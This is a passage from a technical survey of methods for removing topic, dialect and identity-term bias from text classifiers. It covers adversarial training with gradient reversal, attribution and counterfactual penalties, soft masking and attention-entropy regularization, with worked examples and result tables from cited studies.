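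The encoder outputs v = 1, so the probability of anger is 0.73 and the probability of the topic is 0.88. For w, the gradient of the label loss is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, and the gradient of the attribute loss is 2 × (0.88 − 1) = −0.24. Both are negative, because a larger w would make both the anger and the topic easier to predict. The update reverses only the attribute's gradient, and the result depends on λ:

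| λ | g_y − λg_z | New w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | −0.27 | 1.027 |
| 1 | −0.03 | 1.003 |
| 2 | +0.21 | 0.979 |

With λ = 1 the two gradients almost cancel, and with λ = 2 the weight w shrinks even though the sentence is angry. On the calm sentence "The mandate begins on Monday", g_y is +0.73, so both terms lower w. The adversary follows its own gradient without reversal. After "This mandate is disgusting", its weight rises from 2 to about 2.01, so it gets slightly better at predicting the topic from v.

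The toy encoder can remove the topic only by weakening the one number it also uses for anger. A real encoder outputs hundreds of numbers, so in principle it can keep the anger in some combinations of them and remove the topic from others.

Ganin and Lempitsky made the method easy to use by inserting a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the vector forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Standard software can then update all three networks in one pass. Without the minus sign, the encoder would learn to make the attribute easier to detect.

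λ is set by trial and error. When Elazar and Goldberg tried values above 5, training became so unstable that accuracy on the main task never rose above 50 per cent, which is chance. Removing as much topic information as possible may not be the right goal either. Mowery points out that topics only stand in for unidentified biases, so a smaller λ that leaves some of that information in the vector can make sense.

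### Three targets for the encoder

Gradient reversal trains the encoder to raise the adversary's loss. Some researchers instead use swapped labels, training the encoder to make the adversary answer "no topic" for every text with a topic and "topic" for every text without one. Others train the encoder to make the adversary give every answer the same probability. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015) introduced this uniform target for images under the name "domain confusion".

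The three targets produce different gradients. Let p be the probability the adversary gives to the correct answer, and let s be the score it converts into p. The derivative of the encoder's loss with respect to s is 1 − p when the target is to raise the adversary's loss, p when it is swapped labels, and p − ½ when it is a uniform output. A positive derivative means that training pushes p down.

| p | Raise the adversary's loss | Swapped labels | Uniform output |
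|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

The top row shows that gradient reversal gives the encoder almost no gradient when the adversary is confident and correct, which is when the encoder most needs to change. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017) uses swapped labels for this reason, since an adversary often becomes accurate early in training.

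The middle row shows a weakness that both of these methods share. At p = 0.5 the adversary is guessing, but the encoder's training continues to push p down. If the adversary ends up wrong about every text, its accuracy of zero is as bad a sign as an accuracy of 100 per cent, because the vector still identifies the attribute perfectly. For a yes-or-no attribute z coded as 0 or 1, the adversary's answer is then 1 − z, so anyone can recover z by subtracting that answer from 1. In the toy encoder this happens when w falls from 1 to −1. The adversary now gives sentences about government rules a probability of 0.12 and all other sentences 0.88, and changing its weight from 2 to −2 makes it right every time.

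*Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* warns that in practice the two networks can oscillate, because the adversary keeps learning and reverses its predictions, and training then pushes the encoder the other way. Mowery uses swapped labels but updates the adversary on each batch of sentences just before updating the encoder on the same batch. This probably helps, because the adversary can adjust to an inversion before it goes far.

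With a uniform target, the encoder gets no gradient at p = 0.5, and if p falls lower, the gradient pushes it back up. The target also works for attributes with more than two values, where "swapped" has no obvious meaning. But it assumes that an adversary with no information would give every value the same probability. If only a tenth of the texts are in a dialect, that adversary should give the dialect a probability of 0.1, so 0.5 is the wrong target for the encoder.

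### Alternating training and a pool of adversaries

The adversary's loss measures the information in the vector only if the adversary is close to its best. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the networks in turns:

1. Train the encoder and prediction layer on the labels alone until they stop improving. The vector now contains whatever topic information helps with the labels.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and train an adversary to predict the topic from its vectors.
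3. Hold the adversary fixed. Train the encoder and prediction layer to predict the label while pushing the adversary towards a uniform output.
4. Return to step 2.

This failed with a single adversary. After every round of step 3, the adversary's output was uniform, as intended, but in the next round of step 2 it learned to predict the topic accurately again. The encoder had encoded the topic in another form instead of discarding it.

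This can happen in a vector of two numbers. Suppose the first number encodes the topic and the adversary learns to predict the topic from it. Step 3 can meet the uniform target by moving the topic to the second number. The adversary then learns to use the second number and stops using the first, so the next round of step 3 can move the topic back. Each round appears to succeed, but the topic remains in the vector.

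Kumar and colleagues' remedy was to keep the old adversaries. Each round of step 2 trains a new adversary and adds it to a pool, and each update in step 3 uses one picked at random from the pool. Moving the topic back to the first number no longer hides it, because the pool still contains an adversary that reads that number. Elazar and Goldberg also tried several adversaries, but trained them at the same time from different random starting weights, hoping each would pick up a different trace of the attribute.

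### Where the attribute labels come from

The adversary needs attribute labels only during training. The finished classifier consists of the encoder and the prediction layer, and takes only the text as input.

Researchers can sometimes look up people's demographic attributes. Elazar and Goldberg used gender and age labels for 436 Twitter users. Annotators had taken each user's age from a birth date on LinkedIn or estimated it from the year the user started a degree, and had judged gender from the user's name and photograph. This method is slow and works only for people who have put such details online.

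Kumar and colleagues computed their topic labels from the training data. They gave each word w a log odds score lo(w, y) for its link to each native language y, converted the scores into probabilities, and multiplied the probabilities for all the words in a text:

p(w | y) ∝ σ(lo(w, y))

p(y | x) ∝ p(w₁ | y) × p(w₂ | y) × … × p(wₙ | y)

Each post gets a set of proportions, one per language, and a post full of words like "stockholm" gets a high proportion for Swedish regardless of who wrote it. The adversary has to predict these proportions. In one example, an ordinary classifier attributed a post that mentioned Poland to a Polish speaker. The adversarially trained classifier correctly chose Swedish, perhaps because of the phrase "how we would been".

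The formula is also a simple classifier for the label, so the method trains the encoder to discard whatever lets word counts predict the label. This suits native-language identification, where the words most strongly tied to the label are nearly all names of places and politicians. It would suit anger detection less well, because some of the words most strongly tied to anger are insults, and the encoder would learn to discard those too.

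Unsupervised topic models avoid this because they group texts by subject without using the labels. Mowery ran one, BERTopic, on 113,438 unlabelled sentences and set it to produce 50 topics, including one for sentences with no recognisable topic. The adversary predicted only whether a sentence had a recognisable topic. Half of its 4,172 training sentences had one, and Mowery drew more of these from the topics that most often overlapped with anger.

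Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, used the same topic model on collections of text labelled for emotion. They left one topic out of the training data, tested on that topic, and repeated this for every topic. They compared gradient reversal with removing each topic's most typical words. These are the average F1 scores on the unseen topics, multiplied by 100:

| Texts | No correction | Topic words removed | Gradient reversal |
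|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR (personal experiences) | 59 | 59 | 65 |
| enISEAR (personal experiences) | 69 | 54 | 68 |
| crowd-enVENT (personal experiences) | 51 | 51 | 54 |
| Tales (fairy tales) | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| SSEC (political tweets) | 46 | 37 | 23 |

One text in ISEAR described the unexpected death of a close friend. When texts about death were left out of training, the uncorrected classifier predicted joy. Removing topic words changed the prediction to disgust, and gradient reversal changed it to the correct label, sadness. Gradient reversal did better than word removal on all three collections of personal experiences. On the political tweets it halved the score, and Wegge and Klinger think this happened because the classifier had relied so heavily on topics that too little was left to learn from. When topic and emotion are closely tied, removing topic information from an encoder may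 also remove the information it needs to predict emotion.

*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) needs no attribute labels. It attaches a small detector to every layer of the encoder, and each detector predicts, without seeing the task's labels, whether the classifier will get a text right. If a detector is confident that it will, the text counts as biased, because the classifier is assumed to be using a shortcut. Texts that the classifier gets wrong also count as biased. Adversaries at every layer are then trained to distinguish biased texts from the rest, while gradient reversal trains the encoder to make this harder. In a test on the sentiment of tweets, the method reduced a measure of the gap in true positive rates between two dialect groups by 10.6 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.5 per cent. Its definition of bias is weak, because a text can also be easy for good reasons. For example,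 a sentence full of obscenities is easy to label as angry without any shortcut. The definition relies on the view of Gardner and colleagues that all simple correlations are spurious.

### Dialect, where a word list does worst

African American English differs from standard American English in grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary. One harmless tweet that a standard classifier flagged as abusive begins "I am hungry and I am dirty as hell bruh" and later uses "dat" and "dem". To hide the dialect, a list of masked words would need to include "bruh", "dat", "dem" and hundreds of other spellings, and it would still miss the grammar.

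*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses adversarial training to reduce bias against African American English. The paper cites evidence that annotators are more likely to call a tweet abusive if it is in African American English, and that the difference goes away when they are told the likely dialect and the author's race. A classifier can learn this bias from the labels and amplify it.

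They trained on two sets of tweets, one of 100,000 by Founta and colleagues and one of 25,000 by Davidson and colleagues. Neither had dialect labels, so they used an existing model to estimate them, and counted a tweet as African American English if the model gave that at least 80 per cent. (A cut-off turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, a study of emotion classifiers on 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles, scores each tweet for the strength of its dialect instead.)

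The encoder was a small recurrent network. After ordinary training, Xia and colleagues alternated between training the adversary and the classifier for ten rounds, with a uniform target. They weighted the label loss by 0.05 and the adversarial loss by 0.95, equivalent to a λ of 19. Such a high value may be workable because a uniform target no longer changes the encoder once the adversary predicts no better than chance. A pool of adversaries made the dialect harder to predict but did not further reduce false positives. Xia and colleagues suggest that a pool matters more when there are ten attributes to remove, as in Kumar and colleagues' work, than when there is one.

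They measured false positives on the dialect tweets in each dataset, and on a separate sample of 20,000 tweets associated with African American users, all of which they assumed to be harmless:

| Training data | Test tweets | Wrongly labelled as | Standard (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Same dataset | Abusive | 20.9 | 17.7 |
| Founta | Same dataset | Hateful | 3.2 | 2.6 |
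| Founta | Separate sample | Abusive | 16.4 | 14.3 |
| Founta | Separate sample | Hateful | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Davidson | Same dataset | Offensive | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| Davidson | Same dataset | Hateful | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Davidson | Separate sample | Offensive | 23.7 | 24.3 |
| Davidson | Separate sample | Hateful | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Adversarial training on the Founta data reduced every false positive rate and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, to 80.3 per cent, but on the Davidson data it raised every false positive rate. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had marked 97 per cent of the dialect tweets in the Davidson data as toxic, compared with 71 per cent in the Founta data. That left just 49 harmless dialect tweets in the Davidson test set, so the rise in their false positive rate from 38.3 to 42.6 per cent amounts to about two tweets.

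Small numbers cannot explain the rise on the separate sample, though. More likely, dialect and toxicity overlap almost completely in the Davidson data, so training cannot separate them, as with "mandate" and "governor". The successful half of the experiment also lacks false positive rates for other tweets, so it is unclear how much the classifier became fairer and how much it just flagged fewer tweets.

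Okpala, Cheng and colleagues, in *AAEBERT*, later repeated the experiment with larger pretrained models, including BERT and BERTweet, a similar model trained on tweets. They used eight datasets and did compare two groups. For random samples of tweets in African American English and in language associated with white users, they averaged the probability that the classifier gave to each harmful label. These are the averages for "abusive" in the Founta data and "offensive" in the Davidson data:

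| Model and training data | African American English, before | White-associated, before | African American English, after | White-associated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Founta | 0.257 | 0.125 | 0.235 | 0.154 |
| BERTweet, Founta | 0.302 | 0.148 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| BERT, Davidson | 0.357 | 0.139 | 0.498 | 0.316 |
| BERTweet, Davidson | 0.476 | 0.179 | 0.744 | 0.682 |

The two groups' scores became more alike in all four cases. With the Founta data, this was partly because the scores for African American English fell, as they had for Xia and colleagues. With the Davidson data, the scores rose for both groups. BERTweet's averages were nearly equal, but it now rated ordinary tweets from either group as probably offensive. Masking had a similar result when it gave "gay" and "straight" the same high score. A ratio between groups can improve while the classifier gets worse for everyone,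 so reports of the ratio should include the underlying rates.

The design may have contributed. Okpala and colleagues gave their adversary the encoder's vector and a second vector from a model trained on African American English. That model had also supplied the dialect labels, so the adversary could probably have predicted the dialect from the second vector alone. Its errors would then reveal little about the encoder. They also used a λ of 1, and found that performance on the main task dropped when λ was 0.5 or more.

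### How specific the adversary's target should be

The comment "I hate Muslims" mentions a group, the group is religious, and the religion is Islam. An adversary could be trained to predict any of these facts. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) compared these options in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*. They hypothesized that a toxicity classifier benefits from information about whether a comment mentions a group but should ignore which group it is.

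They fine-tuned BERT on 100,000 website comments with labels for 24 identities, which they sorted into five classes such as religion and gender. Each level had its own predictor and its own λ. A positive λ reversed the gradient, so the encoder unlearned that level, while a negative λ trained the encoder to represent it. To test the classifiers on unfamiliar groups, they removed every comment that mentioned a religion from the training data, then measured F1 on comments with and without such mentions:

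| Treatment | No religion mentioned | Religion mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Unlearn whether any group is mentioned | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Unlearn the identity | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Unlearn the identity, learn the class and whether any group is mentioned | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Unlearn the identity and class, learn whether any group is mentioned | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Remove identity-related words | 0.57 | 0.53 |

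Schäfer and colleagues conclude that unlearning specific identities helps a classifier generalize to new ones. But they trained each version only once, so gains this small (0.01 to 0.02) could be due to chance. On nine other datasets of hate speech and abuse, the adversarial versions did no better on average than the uncorrected classifier. The evidence against the broadest target looks stronger, because it lowered the score on familiar groups by 0.07 and didn't raise it on religion. But when the training data included religion, the same target lowered the score by only 0.01.

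Word removal did worst in both columns, but it used a crude word list. Schäfer and colleagues adapted Ramponi and Tonelli's method by replacing the human annotators with an automatic cut-off. When they applied it to the full training data, the list grew to 751 words and included "world" and "europe". The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against unchecked lists than against careful ones.

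Mowery's adversary has the broadest of these targets, since it predicts only whether a sentence has a recognisable topic. An encoder could prevent this prediction and still distinguish one topic from another, for instance by giving sentences about mandates the same vectors as one kind of topicless sentence and sentences about hospitals the same vectors as another. Mowery suggests replacing the yes-or-no target with individual topics, because some are more closely tied to the label than others.

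## The case for keeping the word and limiting its weight

Masking and adversarial training both withhold information from the prediction layer. A third group of methods leaves the word in the text and adds a training penalty that limits how much the word can change the score. Supporters argue that a bias-prone word can also be evidence. For example, some sentences are hateful only because they are about Muslims, even though the word "Muslim" should not make a sentence hateful by itself.

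### When the target is part of the label

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members because they belong to it. A classifier cannot apply this definition without identifying whom a sentence targets. "Death to all capitalists" does not count as hate speech, because capitalists are not a protected group, but the same sentence about a religious group does.

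Masking can make it impossible to label two sentences correctly. If the list of masked words contains both "black" and "white", then "Black power" and "White power" become the same text, although only the second is a white supremacist slogan. A masked classifier must give both the same score, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Using "it" as the placeholder loses even more information. "I really can't stand immigrants" becomes "I really can't stand it", which no longer shows that the complaint is about people.

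A group's name can also help a classifier interpret the rest of the sentence. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that classifiers trained on hate against some groups struggled to recognise hate against others, partly because hateful wording often draws on stereotypes and history specific to one group. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that the services relied too heavily on identity terms but also often missed hate that was implicit or referred to a group by an unfamiliar name. Deleting the familiar names would make more comments resemble the ones these services missed.

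The argument is weaker for other labels. A comment can be rude whoever it is about, and a sentence can be angry whether it concerns a mandate or a timetable. Even for hate speech, the lost information may not matter much. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) reports that masking the names of targeted communities in the training text reduced bias and slightly raised accuracy, although the researchers had expected to lose information.

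### A penalty on the word's contribution

To limit a word's influence, training needs a measure of it. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, use integrated gradients, which compares the real input x with an uninformative baseline x′, such as an empty text. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the gradients along the way:

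IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here f is the predicted probability and x_i is one of the numbers that represent the input. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers that represent it, and the attributions of all the words add up to f(x) − f(x′).

In the logistic regression from the worked example, the starting score is −1.97 and "mandate" has a weight of 2.38. Suppose "disgusting" has a weight of 3.62. "This mandate is disgusting" then scores 4.03, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98, while an empty text has a probability of 0.12. Integrated gradients divides the difference of 0.86 in proportion to the two weights, giving 0.34 to "mandate" and 0.52 to "disgusting".

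Liu and Avci add the squared distance between each listed word's attribution a_i and a target t_i to the ordinary loss:

L = L_y + λ Σ (a_i − t_i)²

The target attribution for identity terms is zero. If "mandate" were on the list, the sentence above would add 0.34²λ, or about 0.12λ, to the loss. Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking the weight of "mandate", while "disgusting" is not penalized. But in logistic regression, the attribution is zero only when the weight is zero, so a strong enough penalty has the same effect as deleting the word. A neural network can also use a word to interpret its neighbours, but integrated gradients counts part of that effect as the word's own contribution, so the penalty limits that effect too.

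Liu and Avci trained a small convolutional network on 95,692 Wikipedia comments, of which 9.7 per cent were toxic. They compared the penalty with retrained masking, using one token for every identity term. They also tested both on templates such as "I am <IDENTITY>" and "I hate <IDENTITY>":

| | No correction | Masking | Attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all comments | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.752 |
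| F1, comments with identity terms | 0.692 | 0.528 | 0.697 |
| AUC, templates | 0.885 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Differences in false positive rate, templates | 2.77 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Differences in false negative rate, templates | 3.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Judging by these F1 scores and the error counts, the masked classifier caught about 38 per cent of the toxic comments containing an identity term, while the other two classifiers caught about 57 per cent.

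Masking scores 0.00 no matter how good the classifier is. The measure adds up how far each identity term's error rate on the templates is from the overall rate. Masking makes all versions of a template identical, so every difference is zero, even if the classifier gets every template wrong. The AUC of 0.930 is more informative, and it is higher than with no correction but lower than with the penalty.

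The single token may have removed useful information, as Liu and Avci suggest, but this cannot fully explain why masking did badly on real comments. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points on comments with identity terms and by 1.6 points on all comments. If masking had lowered accuracy only on comments with identity terms, about three quarters of all comments would have to contain one, and Dixon and colleagues found "gay" in only 0.5 per cent. Masking must therefore also have done worse on many comments without identity terms, so something probably went wrong in the retraining. Garg and colleagues also masked identity terms for a convolutional network trained on Wikipedia comments, and its AUC stayed within 0.002 of the other classifiers they tested. The fall from 0.728 to 0.607 is therefore weak evidence of how much masking usually lowers performance.

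It is also unclear how much evidence the penalty preserved. Liu and Avci set the penalty's weight, λ, to a million. The toxicity score of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, almost the same as the 0.144 for "I am straight". The network's vector for "gay" moved from being closest to swear words to being closest to the padding symbol that fills out short comments, so the classifier was in effect treating the word as a blank. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their method makes the classifier overlook a group name even when someone uses it as an insult.

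### Equal scores for swapped names

Garg and colleagues limit differences between names instead of the effect of each name. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, compares each training comment x with a copy x′ in which a random identity term replaces the original one. It adds the difference between their scores to the loss:

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the ordinary loss, g(x) is the score before the classifier converts it into a probability, and E is the average over possible replacements. The uncorrected classifier gave "Some people are gay" a probability of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a probability of 0.02. These correspond to scores of 3.89 and −3.89, so this pair would add 7.78λ to the loss. After training with λ = 5, both sentences had a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.61 under masking.

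The first two columns below show the average change in predicted probability when Garg and colleagues swapped identity terms in short, non-toxic comments. The last two show the differences between groups in the share of toxic comments caught and the share of non-toxic comments left unflagged.

| | Terms used in training | Held-out terms | Gap in toxic comments caught | Gap in harmless comments passed |
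|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Swapped copies added to training data | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

Pairing generalized to held-out terms better than masking did, but most of the gap remained. With λ = 5, pairing otherwise behaved much like masking, making the groups more alike on harmless comments and less alike on toxic ones. The weak penalty, which is closer to limiting a word's weight, halved the effect of swapping names and slightly reduced the gaps between groups on both kinds of comments.

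A strong penalty also removes differences that should exist. Among test comments with identity terms, the uncorrected classifier caught 83 toxic comments that the λ = 5 version missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these would deserve a different label if they named another group. The λ = 5 version caught 20 toxic comments that the uncorrected classifier missed, and none of their labels depended on which group was named.

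Garg and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where swapping identity terms is less likely to change the correct label. With λ = 1, the average effect of a swap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had made the vectors for these terms nearly the same, and the network uses the same vectors in toxic comments.

### A penalty on the average effect

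Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, try to leave the classifier free to use a group name together with its context. Their measure of a word's importance, called sampling and occlusion, works as follows:

1. A language model generates alternative words around the group name.
2. For each version, the classifier computes its score with the name and with the name blanked out.
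3. The importance φ is the average difference between the two scores.

Training adds α Σ φ(w)² to the loss, summed over the listed names w, where φ(w) is the name's average effect on the score across contexts. If a name raises the score by 1 in a hostile context and lowers it by 1 in an equally likely friendly one, φ is zero and there is no penalty, so the classifier can still use the name in both contexts. Penalizing the name's effect in each sentence separately would discourage this.

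Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab and, separately, on 7,896 sentences from Stormfront. They chose 25 group names for Gab and 10 for Stormfront from the strongest predictors of hate in a linear classifier. For comparison, they deleted the same names from the training and test text. To measure false positives, they used New York Times articles containing the names and assumed that none of the articles were hateful.

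| | Gab: F1 | Gab: recall | Gab: false positives (%) | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: recall | Stormfront: false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9 | 66.8 | 22.2 | 55.4 | 54.4 | 7.7 |
| Names deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 10.2 | 54.6 | 57.0 | 7.5 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 16.8 | 55.6 | 54.3 | 6.1 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 9.9 | 55.0 | 54.4 | 4.6 |

(Each figure is an average of ten runs. The false positive rate is 100 minus the accuracy on the New York Times articles.)

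The Gab results are the best evidence for keeping the word. With α = 1, the penalty reduced false positives as much as deletion did, and the classifier caught 69 per cent of the hateful posts, compared with 60 per cent with deletion. On Stormfront, however, deletion had the higher recall, so there is no sign that it removed useful evidence there. The penalty also had no clear advantage when a classifier trained on one site labelled text from the other. With α = 1, F1 was 39.2 from Gab to Stormfront and 56.8 in the other direction, compared with 39.1 and 55.3 with deletion.

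Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments using the original code. They listed the gain in recall on Gab among the claims they could not reproduce, because their scores were lower overall. But their own results support it, with recall of 66.2 per cent for the penalty and 56.0 per cent for deletion. The reduction in false positives fared worse:

| | Original study (%) | Reproduction (%) |
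|---|---|---|
| Gab, no correction | 22.2 | 29.5 |
| Gab, names deleted | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Gab, penalty with α = 0.1 | 16.8 | 25.4 |
| Stormfront, no correction | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| Stormfront, names deleted | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Stormfront, penalty with α = 1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

On Stormfront, the penalty went from producing the fewest false positives to producing the most. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so neither ranking is reliable. Purohit and colleagues did not report results for α = 1 on Gab, the setting that had given the strongest evidence for the penalty.

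### Masking only some of the time

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, use masking to train a classifier that later reads unmasked text. They have two objections to masking every likely shortcut, which they call hard masking. The tokens that influence a prediction most may be real evidence, and hiding them can change what a sentence means. In a film review, for example, the program could mask "excellent". Their alternative, soft masking, hides the tokens more often in texts where a shortcut seems likely:

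1. Fine-tune BERT on the task and use integrated gradients to find the three most influential tokens in each text.
2. Train a very small network to predict the label from those three tokens alone.
3. Calculate the variance of the small network's probabilities for the different labels, and rescale it to between 0 and 1 within each batch. The result is the probability of masking the three tokens.
4. Train a new classifier on the original texts, with a penalty for giving different predictions to the original and the masked version.

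Suppose the small network gives three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for one text, and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for another. The variances are 0.241 and 0.003. If variances in the batch range from 0 to 0.333, training masks the first text 72 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent of the time. Step 4 measures the difference between predictions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

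These are the accuracies for three tasks, each with a standard test and a harder test designed to expose shortcuts:

| Task and test | No correction | Hard masking | Soft masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference, standard test | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| Natural language inference, harder test (HANS) | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| Fact verification, standard test | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Fact verification, harder test (Symmetric v1) | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
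| Paraphrase detection, standard test | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Paraphrase detection, harder test (PAWS) | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

Soft masking did better than hard masking in every row, but on two of the three harder tests, hard masking already provided most of the gain. The two objections to hard masking also apply less strongly in this comparison, because both versions of the classifier learn from the original text as well. Soft masking does not fully resolve the first objection, since a confident prediction from three tokens may mean that the tokens are a shortcut or that they contain the answer. In the inference data, for instance, the top tokens for "contradiction" were negation words, which often reverse a sentence's meaning.

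### A penalty without a word list

*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) applies a penalty to every token. In each of its 12 layers, BERT builds a new vector for each token by taking a weighted average over all the tokens in the text, and these weights are called attention. If nearly all the attention weight for "girl" falls on "girl" itself, its new vector takes in little of the surrounding sentence. Attanasio and colleagues see this as a sign that the classifier has learned to react to the word alone.

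They measure the spread of attention by its entropy. For token i, they average the attention weights over the parallel parts of a layer, convert the averages into probabilities a_ij with a softmax function, and calculate

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij

In a text of four tokens, average weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 become probabilities of about 0.47, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, with an entropy of 1.28. Evenly spread attention has an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. The total loss is L_C − α Σ_l H^l, where L_C is the ordinary loss and H^l is the average entropy in layer l, so training favours more widely spread attention.

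Attanasio and colleagues compared this with Kennedy and colleagues' penalty. They measured bias by the AUC on template sentences, calculated separately for each identity term and then averaged:

| Dataset | Measure | No correction | Penalty on listed names | Entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | AUC, templates | 71.0 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Misogyny, English | F1 for hate, test set | 70.2 | 60.5 | 70.8 |
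| Misogyny, Italian | AUC, templates | 47.3 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| Misogyny, Italian | F1 for hate, test set | 83.6 | 81.7 | 84.7 |
| Hateful tweets, English | AUC, templates | 69.4 | 56.2 | 74.3 |
| Hateful tweets, English | F1 for hate, test set | 70.1 | 86.2 | 91.9 |

The entropy penalty came first in every row, but only the English misogyny results are persuasive. In Italian, all three classifiers had an AUC below 50 on the templates, which is worse than chance. In the hateful-tweet dataset, 88 per cent of the test examples were hateful, so a classifier that labelled everything hateful would have an F1 of about 94.

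*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the entropy penalty on website comments, with mixed results. Differences between groups in the false negative rate fell for gender (12.0 to 7.1) and religion (30.9 to 26.5) but rose for race (10.0 to 11.7). The average effect of swapping one group for another fell slightly for race, hardly changed for gender and rose for religion. Spreading attention more widely does not prevent a classifier from using a group name, because the representations of other tokens can also carry the name's meaning.

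Penalties on listed names did better in the same study. Wang and colleagues tried several measures of a word's influence, and the penalties consistently reduced differences in false negative rates for race, gender and religion, mostly with little loss of accuracy. They chose the strength of each penalty by balancing accuracy against fairness, which they think is why their results were better than those of an earlier study that had considered only accuracy.

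Penalizing a word's measured influence could also teach a classifier to score well on that measure while still treating groups differently. To test this, Wang and colleagues checked whether a name's measured influence still predicted how much the output changed when they swapped the group. The change in output when the name was blanked out remained a good predictor after training with a penalty, but attention became a much worse one, especially when the penalty had used attention. Auditors should therefore avoid relying on the measure used to train the classifier.

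### Lists, training time and access

Except for the entropy penalty and soft masking, these methods share masking's weakness of needing a list of words. Attanasio and colleagues removed "women" and "woman" from the 24 terms used for Kennedy and colleagues' penalty, then retrained on the English misogyny data. The AUC on templates fell from 78.1 to 68.6, below the 71.0 of the uncorrected classifier, and F1 on the test set fell from 60.5 to 43.7. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) replaces the list with annotators' markings of the words that justify a harmful label in each text, and training penalizes the classifier when its attributions differ from those markings. This takes context into account, but people have to annotate the training data word by word.

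Training also takes longer, because the program has to recalculate each word's influence as the network changes. Liu and Avci's network took 1 minute to train normally and 30 minutes with the penalty, or 6 minutes with a rougher approximation of the integral. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty increased the time for one pass through the Gab data from 5 to almost 20 minutes. A simpler version, which blanks out the name without generating new contexts, took about 13 minutes. On Gab it had about as few false positives as deletion, with recall of 69.7 per cent but lower precision. Soft masking requires training three models.

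Like adversarial training, all these methods must change the classifier's weights. Someone who uses a language model through an online service can change only the text or the instructions. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current models in this way, using HateCheck sentences that were identical except for the group name. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95 per cent. Changing the group name still changed the decision for 0.9 to 10.5 per cent of the hateful templates, depending on the model.

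The groups differed mainly in how much hate the models missed. Two of the models, Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash, missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Their explanations often described the statements about women as personal dislike, or as aimed at one individual. Most of the apparent differences in false positives disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. The models still missed more hate against women after Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions.

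## A test in which hand-picked masking lost to adversarial training

Few researchers have compared masking and adversarial training using the same classifier and the same test sentences. Mowery did so in 2022, in the study of Reddit discussions that supplied the proportions for the worked example. A person chose the words to mask, which should have favoured masking, but adversarial training did much better on the sentences most likely to mislead a biased classifier.

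### The sentences and the word list

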